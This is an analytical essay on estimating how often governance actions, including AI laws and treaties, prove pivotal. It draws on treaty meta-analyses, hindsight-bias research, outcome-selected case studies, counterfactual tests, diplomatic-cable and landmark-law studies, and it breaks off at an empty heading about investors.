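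Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in a study of arms control for AI, argue that a ban's success depends on how desirable it is, meaning how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value, and on how politically feasible it is. American and Soviet leaders seem to have weighed the value of germ weapons differently, and without inspections Washington could not easily find this out. Supporters of the convention say it still made a difference, since no government now openly defends having such weapons. But it did not stop the Soviet germ weapons programme, the largest in history. Years later the United States used Nunn–Lugar money to dismantle a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which the Soviet Union had built to produce anthrax in breach of the convention.

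### Two pauses in biology

In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Researchers kept to the pause, and in February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety measures for riskier experiments. The following year the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach for everyone it funded. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, had opposed the restrictions as unnecessary or too rigid.

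Whether Asilomar was pivotal depends on which outcome is being judged. The conference probably did little to prevent an epidemic, because later research suggested that the hazards were much smaller than scientists had feared. The guidelines became looser within a few years. Asilomar has a better claim to have affected who controlled the research. Members of Congress introduced many bills to regulate recombinant DNA in the late 1970s but passed none of them, and the scientists' own rules were one of the arguments against legislating. Critics fault that result, saying that a small group of researchers settled a public question among themselves and left weapons and ethics off the agenda.

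In 2015 two of the scientists behind Asilomar, Berg and David Baltimore, joined others in urging their colleagues not to edit the genes of human embryos that would become children. That December an international summit declared that going ahead would be irresponsible until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. One laboratory that ignored the 1974 pause would probably have changed little, but one researcher was enough to break the 2015 norm. Still, the norm did not collapse. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he planned to do the same, his country's health ministry called it premature.

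Four pairs are too few to infer what makes an action succeed from what the successes have in common. If each case is equally likely to have or lack a feature, such as "the main producers had a substitute" or "the sponsor paid for compliance", the chance that the feature perfectly separates the four successes from the four failures by luck is 1 in 128, counting features that mark the failures as well as those that mark the successes. Someone who considers 100 such features, all unrelated, therefore has a 54% chance of finding at least one perfect but meaningless pattern. Choosing cases by their outcomes makes this problem worse.

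### Treaties in general

A larger sample makes international agreements look less effective. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved. They registered their plan in advance, searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, finding 224 studies of treaties involving more than two countries. Of these, 82, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail for a meta-analysis, which statistically pools separate studies.

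The treaties fell into six fields: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance. Only trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade even had two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes: it reduced child labour and eased migration to new members. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record. Researchers had linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour, and had found no gain in health.

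Some of these harmful effects may reflect which governments sign. One study found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing the Convention Against Torture, and another found that signatories were more likely to. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, Hoffman and colleagues suggest that authoritarian governments sign such treaties for immediate political advantage. A government that plans a crackdown might sign first to look respectable, and the treaty would then appear to have caused the crackdown. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties (2005)* accepts that such selection is a problem for estimating effects, but argues that a treaty can both attract states that would have complied anyway and hold them to their promises afterwards. Evidence of selection therefore does not prove that a treaty had no effect.

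Among the treaties outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a new treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

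That advice is based on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental ones and none of the 28 others. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore compares 2 environmental treaties that had enforcement with 31 treaties that didn't, so it can't separate the effect of enforcement from anything else that set those two apart. Poirier also told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. The finding is a reason to look at a draft treaty's penalties, but only a weak reason to dismiss a treaty that has none.

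Two other patterns matter for judging a treaty early. Treaties with fewer parties tended to do better, perhaps because large negotiations water down the text until everyone can accept it. Effects also looked largest when researchers measured them from signing. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman writes that studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of entry into force found none. He and Poirier infer that the negotiating process changes behaviour more than the law does. But states may also sign after they have begun to change, and the measured effect would then include a trend that was already under way.

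This review does not directly provide a base rate. Hoffman and colleagues converted the results to Z-statistics so that they could compare studies of very different outcomes. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, not how large it is. An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005 gives a Z of 4, while an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4 gives only 1.25. An average over a field can also hide one treaty that had a large effect. The 53 treaties are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the more than 250,000 in existence, many of which bind only two governments. Still, the review gives good reason to think that most treaties outside trade and finance have little measurable effect, and that Montreal should count as an exception in its field.

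### Claimed wins without a count of attempts

Many AI governance actions start as donor-funded campaigns, so the record of such campaigns is another possible reference class. In 2013, GiveWell's *The track record of policy-oriented philanthropy* examined how often donors had changed public policy. It counted any causal effect on policy as a success, whether or not the policy did good. GiveWell asked several specialists for a systematic study across many campaigns and concluded that none existed.

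The biggest claims were the hardest to check. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity, began a campaign against smoking in 1991 and spent about $700 million on it. It paid for research, trained specialists, set up a campaigning organisation and indirectly supported state lobbying. Its own evaluation credited the campaign with 5.3 to 14.2 million fewer smokers, or $49 to $132 for each person. GiveWell used a rough figure of 10 million, which gives about $70 each, but stressed that it had not checked the numbers. If the foundation caused only a tenth of that reduction, the cost rises to $700 each. Its share of the credit is much less certain than the size of the fall. It is similarly hard to tell how much donors contributed to the Affordable Care Act, which passed in 2010 after advocates had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on health reform over decades.

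In a comment under the review, Aaron Dorfman of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy wrote that his organisation had spent three years and about $1 million documenting 400 policy wins in seven places, with a return of $115 for each dollar. GiveWell called it the most systematic attempt it had seen, but asked for more evidence that the groups had caused the wins. The list also leaves out the campaigns that lost, which is just as serious a gap for a forecaster. Without them, the success rate is unknown, since 400 wins could come from 500 campaigns or from 40,000.

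### Four hits among how many?

The same gap affects the four famous successes. Suppose all four were pivotal and a judge finds 40 comparable actions, including those four. The share is then 10%, and sampling error gives a 95% interval from 2.8% to 23.7%. If the true rate were 2.8%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of four or more pivotal actions in 40, and if it were 23.7%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of four or fewer. The table repeats the calculation for 400 comparable actions, and for a sceptic who accepts only two of the four successes.

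| Pivotal actions | Comparable actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10% | 2.8% to 23.7% |
| 2 | 40 | 5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| 4 | 400 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.5% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.5% | 0.06% to 1.8% |

With four hits, the intervals for reference classes of 40 and 400 cases do not overlap. Switching between the classes changes the estimate tenfold. Sampling error could make either estimate wrong by a factor of about 3.6 at most, and rejecting two of the hits would halve the estimate. A judge who reports "10%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 24%" has therefore left out the largest source of doubt, the choice of reference class. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the cases as independent. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 as part of the same bargain that removed its warheads, so two of the four hits share some of their evidence.

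Proposed actions and adopted actions can both be correct reference classes if they answer different questions. Suppose that governments and scientists proposed 400 actions and adopted 40, of which four proved pivotal. A proposal then has a 1% chance of proving pivotal, and an adopted action has a 10% chance. The Baruch Plan belongs only among the proposals, because the states that mattered never adopted it, while Kyoto belongs in both classes. A judge should start near 1% for a bill in committee and may raise the figure once it becomes law. Applying the 10% to a draft treaty assumes that states will sign it.

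The 40 might instead be the best-known of 400 adopted actions, which is much more worrying. Then the step from 1% to 10% depends on fame, and actions often become famous because they worked. A forecaster looking at a new law can't use its later fame. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fixing the membership rule from facts available at the time, such as "every multilateral treaty on a weapon or hazardous substance that opened for signature between 1945 and 2000", and only then looking for hits. The past attempts at arms control that Scharre and Lamberth analysed are a good starting point because they include failures as well as successes. A full count would probably also find more hits, because some pivotal actions are obscure. A class of 400 may contain six or eight rather than four, but it would take 40 to bring the share back to 10%.

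The earlier estimates of inequality provide one more check. If "very large" means at least ten times the average effect, at most one action in ten can qualify unless some of the others do harm. Four hits in 40 is that limit, and it is possible only if the other 36 actions achieved nothing in total. Kyoto's 7% cut in domestic emissions suggests they achieved something. So a 10% base rate is hard to defend for this bar, even in a narrow class, and a judge who prefers that rate must be using a lower bar.

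A judge who is still unsure which class fits can take a weighted average of their base rates. Weighting the narrow class at 20% and the wide class at 80% gives 2.8%, and equal weights give 5.5%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the written forecast should state them beside the result. A reader who would give the narrow class no weight can then go back to 1% without redoing the rest.

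## Allowing for hindsight when learning from past cases

Everyone who studies the Montreal Protocol today knows that it worked, whereas someone judging a new AI law doesn't know how it will turn out. Collecting a fair list of past successes and failures doesn't remove this difference. Knowing an outcome makes it seem more likely than it was, and affects which cases people study and how they explain them.

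### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. That passage described the difficult mountains, the bravery of the Gurkhas and the early British setbacks. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading an extra sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so three of the four groups read something false.

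Students who had read no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, with four reported outcomes each time. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the gap for the British victory was the largest. The outcome students had read also affected which facts they thought mattered. On a seven-point scale of importance, those who believed that the British had won gave an average of 5.78 to the statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

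Some of this change could be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four identical struggles, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then hears of another Gurkha victory. She can properly raise her estimate of their chances, perhaps from two in four to three in five. But such learning can't explain his second experiment, in which he told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than did students who had not been told. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. A judge who asks what a sensible official expected of a treaty in 1987 is also trying to guess the views of people who did not know the outcome.

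Later studies mostly confirm the bias but disagree about its size. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. For groups of equal size, that is about 0.35 standard deviations, nearly the same as the later result. Only 12 of the 95 studies in the later review were unpublished, so missing null results may have raised its average.

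Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, but its summary is so similar to Seda's that both may describe the same sample.

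A judge can use Fischhoff's figures to make a rough correction for hindsight. On average, reading that an outcome had happened about doubled the odds people gave it, and the multiple ranged from 1.2 to 3.5. Suppose a judge looks back at a successful treaty and thinks it had a 70% chance of success when governments signed it, which is odds of 7 to 3. Halving those odds gives 3.5 to 3, or 54%. Dividing them by 3.5 or 1.2 instead gives 40% or 66%. The correction should probably be smaller for real treaties, because Guilbault and colleagues found weaker effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions.

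Records from before the outcome are more reliable than later recollections. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to forecast the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their forecasts. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. A negotiator's memoir is therefore poor evidence of what she expected during the talks, and a letter she wrote at the time is much better.

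Records can't prevent a judge from feeling that the result was bound to happen. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, treat this feeling as separate from a false memory and report that considering other explanations for the outcome can weaken it. For example, a judge could imagine that the Montreal Protocol had failed and write a paragraph explaining why. But she should not rely on this alone, because attempts to reduce the bias did not produce smaller effects in the studies that Guilbault and colleagues pooled.

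### Choosing cases by their outcome

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains why it is misleading to ask what the great successes had in common, as reports on how to govern a new technology often do. She tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases she chose without regard to outcome, and each time her conclusions differed from the original ones.

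An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that governments adopted 100 measures against dangerous technologies, and four proved pivotal.

| Feature of the measure | Among the 4 pivotal | Among the 96 others | Chance of being pivotal, given the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its sponsors called the danger urgent | 4 | 96 | 4 in 100, or 4% |
| The main producers had a substitute | 3 | 9 | 3 in 12, or 25% |

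The sponsors of every measure called the danger urgent, so urgency doesn't help predict which measures will prove pivotal. A substitute raises the chance from 4% to 25%, and without one the chance falls to 1 in 88. Someone who studies only the four pivotal measures will think urgency matters more, because all four had sponsors who called the danger urgent but only three had a substitute.

To apply this to a class of actions with a different base rate, we can divide the feature's frequency among the successes by its frequency among the failures. For the substitute, that is 75% divided by 9.4%, or 8, so finding one multiplies the odds by eight. A new law's probability would rise from 1% to about 7.5%. For urgency the ratio is 1, so finding it doesn't change the odds. But the figure of 8 depends on only four successes. If one more of them had lacked a substitute, it would have been 5.3.

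A feature can matter even if many failures share it. Geddes criticised Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help to cause social revolutions. Jasjeet Sekhon replied that the criticism is valid if Skocpol meant that a threat always leads to revolution, but that Geddes's own data support Skocpol if she meant only that a threat makes revolution more likely. Similarly, a few measures that failed even though a substitute existed would not be a good reason to ignore substitutes. The judge has to compare success rates with and without the feature, which means listing the failures before looking for features that might explain the successes.

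### Mistaking a story for a cause

After a disaster, investigators often find a message that predicted it. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, described such messages as signals that routine information had obscured. The political scientist James Wirtz's "First Law of Intelligence Failure" is that enough clues always exist beforehand. It makes a satisfying story to say that officials missed the warnings. According to Roese and Vohs, the better the story, the stronger the hindsight bias. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people accept that the future has many possible causes and results but explain the past as if one cause had led to one result.

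Two events surprised Washington in 1979: the fall of the Shah of Iran in February and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, checked whether warning signs were more common before these events than in the quiet years up to the mid-1970s. They used declassified State Department cables from 1973 onwards, about 31,300 on Iran and 14,200 on Afghanistan after they removed duplicates and unreadable texts.

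A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar numbers. To find possible signals, Kern and colleagues divided the cables into overlapping 90-day periods and used an algorithm to flag those that were unlike the others in their period. They repeated this with nine settings and kept the cables that at least three settings flagged. To find patterns not visible in any single cable, they also calculated the average and spread of the cables' numbers in each 30-day period and searched for abrupt changes in either.

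Unusual cables did not cluster before the two crises, and were slightly more common in the first half of the period. One unusual 1978 cable described reports that Ruhollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, was getting arms from Libya, which now looks like a clear warning. But cables from 1973 and 1976 reported student unrest that came to nothing. Abrupt changes became more frequent as the crises approached, but they were not exceptionally large compared with earlier years. Officials received a steady flow of ambiguous reports both before the crises and in the quiet years.

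Kern and colleagues measured how unusual a cable was, not how important it was. One strong outlier was about the trade in dried apricots, and a routine-looking cable containing a decisive fact might have escaped notice. They ran no statistical tests, because no clear date separates the years of success from the years of failure. They also had only diplomatic traffic, while analysts at the time had other sources. So their results don't show that nobody could have foreseen these events, but they do show that a prescient cable proves little until someone has counted the similar cables that were wrong. Similarly, a judge who finds an early speech predicting that a treaty would change the world should look for equally confident speeches about treaties that didn't.

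### Testing a claim about what would have happened

Claims about what would have happened without an action are easy to make and hard to refute. The political scientist Jack Levy points out that leaders defend their policies by stressing the disasters that other choices would have caused. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that scholars who rely on counterfactuals should make them explicit and defend them. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed criteria for telling plausible ones from implausible ones. A judge can apply the most useful criteria as three tests:

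- The claim should change the past as little as possible.
- It should state each step between the change and the result, with a reason to believe that step.
- The change and the steps should be consistent with established facts and with one another.

One example is the claim that the Shah would have kept his throne if Washington had acted on its ambassador's telegram. Ambassador Sullivan sent the telegram, titled "Thinking the Unthinkable", on 9 November 1978. He reported that the Shah's authority had shrunk considerably and discussed what might follow if the Shah fell, but Washington did not act on it.

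The change may be larger than it looks. Sullivan really did send the telegram, but the claim leaves out what Washington would have done. Suppose officials had decided within a week to press the Shah to share power with moderate opponents. A government ready to do that would probably have been watching Iran more closely for months, which means much more of the past would have to be different.

For the claim to be true, officials would have had to agree on the plan, the Shah to accept it, the protests to subside, and the army to stay loyal. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four was 24%. So the claim is probably false, even with fairly generous assumptions.

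The facts count against it too. Deadly protests had begun in January 1978. The Shah declared martial law in September and formed a military government five days before the telegram, and neither ended the unrest. Many Iranians were angry about shortages of food and jobs and about the regime's brutality, and a new policy in Washington would not have changed those problems quickly. A more modest claim does pass the tests, namely that the Shah's departure in January 1979 would have surprised officials less if they had followed Iran more closely in 1978.

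Some scholars consider criteria like these unrealistic and too restrictive. A claim can also meet them and still be false, since several incompatible claims about the same event can all pass. But meeting them requires stating which step the argument depends on, and documents can often confirm or refute that step.

### Predicting the undocumented past

Retrodiction means predicting something about the past that nobody has yet documented, or that the predictor has not seen, and then checking the prediction. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues argue in *Predicting the Past* (2025) that historians already do this without admitting it. For example, at least one historian concluded without direct evidence that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped being an issue in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt became close. He was in effect predicting what the archives held. Later discoveries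 showed that the debts kept causing diplomatic tension for decades.

Nobody can look up a counterfactual, but a retrodiction is about what did happen, so new evidence can prove it wrong. Gill and colleagues suggest four ways of making and testing them:

1. add specific predictions, with levels of confidence, to a published article;
2. register predictions before visiting an archive or interviewing witnesses;
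3. find predictions in other people's work and check them against new evidence;
4. hold tournaments, in which organisers who know what newly released documents contain ask historians to predict it.

They report no results from such a tournament, so it is still unclear how good historians are at retrodiction.

The method can test claims about why a governance action worked. Suppose a judge believes that a country joined the Montreal Protocol because it feared the treaty's trade restrictions. She can predict, with 80% confidence, that the files from that year show officials discussing lost exports, and then read the files to check. If she makes 20 predictions like this and only 11 come true, she has been overconfident. If each prediction had really had an 80% chance of coming true, 11 or fewer would have done so only about 1% of the time.

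Judges may not have access to the records of recent cases. The UK National Archives keeps many government documents closed for twenty years, so files on British AI policy from 2023 may stay closed until the 2040s, although leaks and witnesses may reveal some of their contents earlier. Kern and colleagues also note that intelligence successes are more likely than failures to stay classified, so even a researcher who reads every open file will see a disproportionate share of failures. Judges can start with older actions whose files are already open, provided that they write their predictions before reading the files.

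### What past cases can still show

Roese and Vohs think that knowing the outcome helps people plan what to do next, but leads to errors when they use it to judge what someone should have known earlier. Forecasters can therefore learn a good deal from history.

A single case can refute a general rule. Biologists kept to the 1974 pause although no law required it, so it is false that researchers hold back only under threat of legal penalties. The Soviet germ weapons programme grew after Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons, so it is also false that signing a treaty ensures compliance. If an argument for or against an AI treaty depends on either rule, someone assessing it can reject that step. These cases do not show how often the rules fail.

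Past records can also show how often the same sign appeared whether or not anything followed, which a list of famous successes leaves out. For the Shah's fall, this meant counting the unusual cables from years when nothing happened. For a bill whose supporters stress that both parties back it, it would mean counting earlier bills with bipartisan support, including those that changed nothing.

Old documents also show what people could have known. In May 1977 the State Department judged the Shah's position at home stronger than at any earlier time in his rule, so an official who trusted its assessment would have expected him to survive. An observer in 1997 who knew of the US Senate's unanimous vote before Kyoto could have judged American ratification very unlikely. The treaty needed the Senate's consent, whereas the State Department was assessing a foreign regime from outside. Two cases can't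 show that votes of this kind are generally the better guide, but one could test the idea on a larger set of treaties.

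## Checking how well people have spotted what later mattered

To find out how often people recognise an important event when it happens, researchers need many judgements recorded at the time and a later verdict on each. They have collected such records for diplomatic cables, American laws, new companies and forecasts about world politics.

### Danto's ideal chronicler

Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that nobody can know an event's historical significance while it is happening. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything about the world's present and past and can combine this information without limit. In one of his examples, even she could not write in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the later fighting that made it a thirty-year war had not yet happened. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) gives the storming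 of the Bastille as another example. To see its significance on 14 July 1789, the chronicler would have had to predict both the French Revolution and the new idea of sovereignty that later revolutionaries took from it.

Danto's argument applies to governance actions because whether an action is pivotal depends on later events. A new AI agency may matter a great deal if a disaster happens in its third year and very little if none ever does, and nobody can observe in advance whether one will happen. Significance in Danto's sense also depends partly on what later historians care about, but an action can be pivotal without their attention, since a law can make a large difference that no historian notices.

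The argument rules out certainty, but people can still make good guesses. They called the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall historic when they happened, and still do. But people also use the word freely. In a simple web search, Risi and colleagues found more than 100 uses of the phrase "historic moment" a month. Researchers therefore have to measure how often such guesses are right.

### Nearly two million diplomatic cables

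Risi and colleagues used 1,952,029 cables that the State Department and its embassies exchanged from 1973 to 1979. Most were routine, such as those about travel schedules and embassy receptions. To measure which cables later mattered, they used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history, which by law must give a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" account of American foreign policy. Its historians choose the documents decades after the events, and they included 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%.

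To measure how important each cable seemed at the time, Risi and colleagues used the markings that diplomats put on their own cables. A diplomat could classify a cable as secret, mark it urgent, or flag it for the president or the secretary of state. Other labels showed that it was administrative. Two historians who knew the period gave each of 22 markings a positive or negative weight, and a cable's importance score was the sum of the weights of its markings.

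They also built a machine learning model as a stand-in for Danto's chronicler. It used each cable's markings, other metadata and the subjects of its text. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978 to learn which kinds historians had chosen, then tested it on those from 1979. Historians had selected 168 of the 321,654 cables in the test.

| Cables from 1979 | Diplomats' markings | Trained model |
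|---|---|---|
| Cables picked | 770 | 200 |
| Picks that historians selected | 17 | 27 |
| Picks that historians did not select | 753 | 173 |
| Selected cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |

Precision is the share of picks that were right, and recall is the share of all the right items that were picked. For the markings, precision is 17 out of 770 and recall is 17 out of 168. Both measures are necessary, because picking everything gives perfect recall, and picking only the safest case often gives high precision.

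Historians selected about 0.05% of the 1979 cables, or one in 1,900. A cable picked by its markings was about 42 times as likely as an average cable to be one the historians selected, and a cable picked by the model was about 260 times as likely. But 98% of the picks based on markings and 86% of the model's picks were wrong, and the two methods missed about 90% and 84% of the cables the historians selected. A shortlist can therefore be far better than chance even if most of its entries are wrong and it misses most of the right ones.

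The same can happen with a shortlist of governance actions. If 2 of 200 actions will prove pivotal and an analyst shortlists ten, including one of the two, the proportion of pivotal actions is ten times higher in her shortlist than in the full 200. But her precision is 10%, because nine of her ten picks are wrong, and her recall is 50%, because she missed one of the two pivotal actions.

Precision is low mostly because the selected cables are so rare. A score above the cut-off was 43 times as common among the selected cables (10.1%) as among the rest (0.23%). If historians had selected 1% of all cables and the markings had separated them equally well, about 30% of the picks would have been right. Recall would still have been 10%, because it doesn't depend on how rare the selected cables are. Risi and colleagues showed the effect of rarity by also testing the markings on samples with a larger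 share of selected cables. They measured success with the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so that 1 is perfect. The best F1 score was 0.86 when half the cables in the sample were selected ones, 0.33 when there were 50 unselected cables for each selected one, and 0.05 in the full collection. A pundit who can tell a landmark from a routine measure when shown one of each may therefore do badly at picking out the landmarks from a year's worth of bills.

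Together, the markings and the model found 41 of the 168 cables, and only three of those appeared in both lists. The two methods agreed on 32 cables, but 29 of those picks were wrong. The 25 unselected cables with the highest importance scores were nearly all secret, and many carried the most urgent labels. Diplomats were marking what was sensitive that week, while the model gave more weight to subject matter, such as military strategy and consequential negotiations. It ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although the cable's author had not marked it as urgent.

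Some of the model's wrong picks may not be real mistakes, because important events produced many cables and historians needed only a few of them. Risi and colleagues read the 173 wrong picks and found that 83 were on the same subjects as the right ones. Counting those as right would raise precision to 55%, but the model would still have missed the same cables. One missed cable, which had the second-lowest score of any that historians selected, came from a review of a policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and administrative, and no other cable like it appears in the volumes for those years. Scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights, mostly because of what happened afterwards, which is how Danto said significance arises.

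In other respects the test was easier than real forecasting. The model learned from historians' choices about 1973 to 1978, which nobody could have known in 1979. Risi and colleagues also set each cut-off where it gave the best F1 score on the 1979 cables, whereas a forecaster has to choose a cut-off before seeing the answers. They think a version designed for recall could find more than 80% of the selected cables, but with many more wrong picks. That might suit someone who only wants a list of actions to look at more closely.

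However, historians do not select documents purely by causal effect. An official history includes documents that explain what the government knew and did, so it may include a cable about a crisis that would have happened anyway and omit a dull technical decision that changed a great deal. Historians' tastes also add noise that a direct measure of effects would not contain. The cables are therefore good evidence of how hard it is to find rare items in a large collection, but weaker evidence of how hard it is to judge the effect of any one law or treaty.

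### Landmark laws, then and later

Laws are closer to governance actions, and scholars have rated them both soon after they passed and long afterwards. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew asked whether Congress passes fewer important laws when the president's party does not control it. He made two lists of landmark laws passed since 1947. For the first, he chose laws that journalists called outstanding by the standard of any session in *New York Times* and *Washington Post* stories summing up each session of Congress. For the second, he used histories of particular policy areas, written later by specialists.

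Mayhew counted 267 laws in all. Clinton and Lapinski (2006), in *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994*, counted 216 of 16,933 laws on the journalists' list and 197 of 15,878 on the specialists' list. Together the lists have 413 entries but only 267 different laws, so they share about 146, or roughly 70% of each list, though the three totals cover slightly different years. Journalists at the time found about 70% of the laws that specialists later considered landmarks, and specialists later chose about 70% of the laws the journalists had picked. Chance can't explain this agreement, because the specialists chose only 1.2% of all laws.

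This is a much better record than the diplomats', possibly because Congress debates its laws in public and a journalist reviewing a session can compare a few hundred of them, whereas a diplomat marked each cable on the day he sent it. But some of the 70% probably reflects lasting fame, because the two verdicts on a law are not fully independent. A law that was famous when it passed is more likely to attract a historian, and specialists may have read the same newspapers.

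The lists also differ systematically. *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* (Howell, Adler and colleagues, 2000) found that when government was divided, Congress passed about 30% fewer laws that journalists called landmarks, but more laws that only specialists recognised. Mayhew had combined the lists and found no effect, because the two trends offset each other. Journalists may be more likely to overlook the importance of laws that pass without a president's programme behind them. Howell and colleagues did not test that explanation, but it is a reason to look more closely at AI measures that attract little attention, such as a clause in a defence budget.

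Howell and colleagues classified all 17,663 public laws of the period as landmark, important, ordinary or minor. Under divided government, Congress passed about as many important laws as under unified government, and more minor ones. A simple count of the AI laws a legislature passes could therefore rise while the number of landmark laws falls.

Clinton and Lapinski combined many more opinions, using 20 raters to assess all 37,766 public laws from 1877 to 1994. The raters included Mayhew's two lists, journals that reviewed each session of Congress, and histories of presidents. Six raters judged the laws around the time they passed, and 14 judged them in retrospect. At least one rater named 3,591 of the laws, or 9.5%. Of those, 2,164 were named by only one rater, and only 12 were named by every rater who covered their period, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

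Raters disagree partly because they use different thresholds for importance. For 1981, Mayhew named two important laws, and the historian Stephen Stathis named the same two and four others, including one that restricted military aid to El Salvador. One retrospective rater found 16 landmarks among 21,741 laws (0.07%), while Howell and colleagues counted 2,282 of 17,667 (13%) as at least worth a mention in the press. The base rate of significant laws therefore depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

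To allow for this, Clinton and Lapinski used a model from educational testing. A mention from a generous rater is weak evidence of a law's significance, just as an exam question that everyone answers correctly does little to identify the best students. The chance that a rater names a law is F((z − τ)/σ), where z is the law's true significance, τ is the rater's bar for naming a law, σ is how noisily the rater perceives significance, and F turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model estimates z, τ and σ from the pattern of mentions. A law that one strict rater names can rank above a law that three lenient raters name. For laws that nobody mentioned, the model estimates significance from clues such as how many pages of the *Congressional Record* discuss them.

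The model assumes that all raters judge on one scale, whether they wrote at the time or decades later. Clinton and Lapinski tested this by adding a second scale, which barely improved the fit. With one scale, the model predicts 98.6% of the ratings correctly. But by their counts, raters named only about 2% of the laws they covered, so predicting that no rater ever names a law would be right about 98% of the time. Among the 3,591 laws with a mention, the two scales gave different estimates for 25%, partly because of how they had set up the test. Early and late raters probably share a rough idea of importance, but the evidence doesn't show that they rank the top laws in the same order.

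Even with 20 raters, the ranking at the top is imprecise. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 scores 1.86, and the Civil Rights Act of 1957, which its sponsors weakened to get it passed, scores 1.10. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.5, so the model only weakly distinguishes a law that transformed American life from one that did not.

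All these lists measure how notable a law was. Clinton and Lapinski define a significant law as one that a reputable observer found noteworthy, because nobody has a workable way to measure consequences across thousands of laws. A law can be listed because it was controversial or symbolic. Mayhew's lists include 1.2% to 1.3% of laws, which is close to the 1% starting figure for very large effects, but partly because of where he happened to set his threshold. If some notable laws changed little, the share that proved pivotal was probably lower.

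### Investors who wrote down their scores

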